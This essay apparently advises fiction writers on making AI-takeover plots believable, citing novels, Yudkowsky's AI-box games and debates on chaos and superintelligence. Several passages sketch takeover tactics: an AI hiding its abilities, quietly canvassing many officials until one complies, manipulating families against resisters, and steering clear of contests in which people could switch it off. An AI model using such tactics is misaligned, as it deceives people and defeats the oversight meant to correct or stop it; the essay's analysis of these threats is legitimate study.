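Safahi's novel *Please Don't Let the AI Read This* (2026) describes a plan of this kind. Hexelon, an AI that runs the world's factories, hospitals and power grids, has turned against people. They spend months secretly preparing to cut its network everywhere at once, so that it breaks into thousands of small, confused minds. Many readers would have suggested the same plan. However, the disaster starts because one man replaces an instruction to wait for human approval with an instruction to proceed.

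A foolish decision made before the plot begins, as in *Colossus*, is just as damaging, and authors are more likely to overlook it. They can fix it by giving the decision a reason that would persuade a sensible person. If the president learned that Guardian would be ready in a month and would react faster than any human commander, handing over the missiles would be a gamble that a careful leader might take. It would help even more if Colossus had an off switch and had to talk someone out of using it.

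### When a secret weapon settles it

Growiec's AI could have won without the virus. In his story, another third of humanity refuses to believe that the AI is acting on its own and blames the resisters. The AI also keeps its chat service running until after it releases the virus, so for most of the fighting it knows what its users are worried about. When the resisters cut the undersea cables, hospitals would presumably suffer. The AI could help those hospitals keep working and let patients' families find out who had cut the cables. The families might then tell the police where the resisters were meeting. The AI would win even though the resisters still had bombs and its robots still broke down.

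Another fix is to give people the weapon too. If both sides have the same virus or the same missiles, readers will look for another reason why one side wins. If the AI must be the only side with a weapon, readers should see it get the weapon by making a good choice.

Hexelon's robots are a borderline case. People put them in every electrical substation to do maintenance, and one morning the robots cut the power across a continent. An army could have done that, so at this point humanity is only outgunned. But by mid-morning the lights are back on and everything works better than the day before, which Safahi considers worse than the darkness. Restoring the power is a cleverer move than cutting it, because people who want to fight Hexelon now have to persuade their neighbours to give up a service that has just improved.

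### When nobody hears the persuasion

In many stories an AI can talk anyone into anything, but the author cuts away before it speaks. Yudkowsky may have encouraged this. In 2002 he twice played an AI confined to a computer, talking by text for at least two hours with a volunteer who played its guard. He persuaded both guards to let him out and never published what he had said. He later played three more games for money, winning one and losing two, but people tend to remember the unexplained wins.

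AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives some reason to doubt that irresistible words exist. An AI might search for them by simulating a person's brain and trying one message after another until something worked. But parts of the brain seem to be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in them grow very quickly. Where this is so, even the best possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. The article allows that a lot of human behaviour is predictable anyway, and it doesn't rule out an AI that persuades better than people do. It suggests comparing the AI with the most effective brainwashing humans have managed.

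Xerxes picks the right person, Vanessa, and asks her for a modest favour when refusing would spoil her afternoon. Nothing it says to her is irresistible. The AI's skill lies in choosing whom to ask and what to ask for, so an author can write a scene like this without being a genius at persuasion.

The AI can also succeed when most people refuse it. If only one official in fifty would agree to some request, an AI that asks 200 of them has a 98% chance of getting at least one yes. Nearly all the others will refuse, so the request has to sound too dull to report. Showing one or two refusals would make the eventual yes easier to believe.

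### When the AI foresees everything

AI Impacts describes a kind of story that people tell about superhuman AI. An AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, which ends with somebody building the factories that will kill everyone. AI Impacts admits in a footnote that this is a spoken tradition and that it had found no written example. Many novels and films have milder versions, in which the villain turns out to have planned for every accident.

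*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) objects that no amount of intelligence would make such a plan possible. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than historical averages for the same place. Better instruments extend a forecast only a little, and quantum physics limits how precise any instrument can be.

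Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked out an example. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about five times. An atom is roughly 0.1 nanometres across, so if the uncertainty starts at that size, then after 12 bounces it is

0.1 nanometres × 5^12 ≈ 2.4 centimetres

which is about the size of a disk, and the ball could go almost anywhere. Somebody who can measure only to a tenth of a millimetre reaches the same point after three or four bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely therefore buys only eight or nine more bounces. An AI that needs a stranger's mood to affect a chain of twenty other strangers has a similar problem.

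In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus objects to all-powerful planners for a more everyday reason. He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of "friction", meaning everything that goes wrong when armies try to carry out a plan. Vladimir Putin expected a quick victory in Ukraine partly because his spies and officers told him what he wanted to hear. Uber and Lyft drivers have cooperated to trick the software that manages them into raising prices. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, only the humans meet friction. People's greed and stupidity always help the machine, which he calls "bad science fiction".

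He would prefer a black comedy in which an AI simulates its conquest of the world. Swindlers cheat it, and much of its data is fake, some of it made by other AIs. It predicts how conservatives and liberals will respond to a disease but gets the two reversed. When it tries to buy land, elderly residents block the development. The AI decides that humans aren't worth ruling and tries to run a social media company instead, but fails at that too.

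Elkus is right about the fiction, and he concedes that his objections don't decisively refute the danger. Friction affects both sides. The spies who lie to an AI's agents will also lie to the government trying to stop it, and the government will probably take longer to detect the lies.

Readers of Heninger's article, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, made a similar reply about chaos. Professional pinball players can't predict twelve bounces either. They catch the ball on a flipper and keep sending it up the same safe ramp, and according to one commenter, they can keep a ball in play for days. The same commenter listed ways to get a high score without any prediction, including using magnets, hiring a professional and faking a photo of the score. Another wrote that an AI doesn't need to beat physics and "just needs to beat humans."

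*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that if chaotic, unpredictable systems made planning hopeless, humans couldn't plan either. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* expected a capable AI to choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Gwern seems to have had this in mind, since Clippy's campaign against human cooperation opens with a version of the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about predicting what is stable and controlling what is unstable.

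The AI therefore needs to choose better than its opponents, but it can still be wrong quite often. If it has a 60% chance of winning each separate contest with people, it has about a 98% chance of winning more than half of 101 contests. This is true only if no single defeat is fatal, so the AI's most important task is to avoid contests in which people could switch it off for good.

Even a superhuman AI has limits. One sceptic in the pinball discussion pointed out that a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones, just as a chess engine loses if its handicap is too large. The sceptic also doubted that an AI could design a deadly virus by thought alone, without many laboratory experiments. Someone replied that people are giving AIs as many stones as they can. Growiec's AI does release an untested virus, and is surprised when it kills far more people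 than the half or so it had intended. This mistake makes the AI more believable, since nobody could have calculated the result in advance.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps more with short-term goals than long-term ones. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts their conclusion that people with simpler AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. But their idea suggests that a good way to plot the AI's campaign is as many short contests, with the AI learning the result of each before starting the next.

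Asimov's Machines already work like this. They notice when an executive has disobeyed them and change their next instructions to allow for it, without having foreseen who it would be. Or suppose an AI wants an hour alone with a government minister, and fog closes the airport. A more believable AI hears about the fog when everybody else does, and buys the last seat beside him on the train before his own staff have found the timetable. An AI that foresees everything would have booked him on a certain flight a month earlier, knowing that the fog would ground it. In the first version, readers can see why the plan worked, and the author doesn't have to pretend that anyone can forecast fog a month ahead.

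### When the feats go out of date

Authors often show that an AI is a genius by having it do something no machine has done. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL beats an astronaut at chess, which any phone can do now. Mathematics seemed a safer choice for a long time. In Gwern's story, the early Clippy has taken over a billion devices but "could not solve any Millennium Prize problems", seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The much more capable Clippy2 looks back on that failure with pity.

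Real AI has already helped solve two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that computers can check, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

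This means that the result Sable hides at Galvanic can no longer show that it is far ahead of real machines. According to AI in Context's list of differences between the book and the video, that result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Sable holds back to avoid attention. Yudkowsky and Soares were right that a proof would attract attention, and Yudkowsky himself called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. If Galvanic's engineers lived in 2027, they might even become suspicious when their best model failed to prove something that another company's model had already proved.

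Sable's caution has aged better than its mathematics, since readers can still admire an AI that hides its strength, whatever that strength is. Gwern's plot has also aged well, because Clippy wins through theft and deception, and the line about the prize problems is only a joke at Clippy's expense.

Expert forecasts would have given an author little warning. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and a group of skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Claude needed much less computing power than the AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which turned the whole solar system into computers to work on the hypothesis.

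Mathematical feats become dated, and even before they do, they are weak evidence of the kind of intelligence these stories need. Understanding AI raises the possibility that an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The real proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also make a poor scene, because readers would know that it was correct but couldn't see why it worked. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the view of James Maynard, a leading mathematician at Oxford, that no human yet fully understands the proof.

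In *Colossus*, the machines Colossus and Guardian begin their conversation with simple multiplication and soon reach mathematics that the watching scientists have never seen. This feat has aged well because the film doesn't name a problem that someone could since have solved. The audience judges the machines by the scientists' reactions, so the scene works only if the scientists seem to know their subject.

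A safer choice is to measure the AI against an opponent in the story who has the best tools of the day. If a bank's AI has searched the bank's software for a year without finding a way in, and the superhuman AI finds one in a morning, the gap between them will still impress readers when both machines are outdated.
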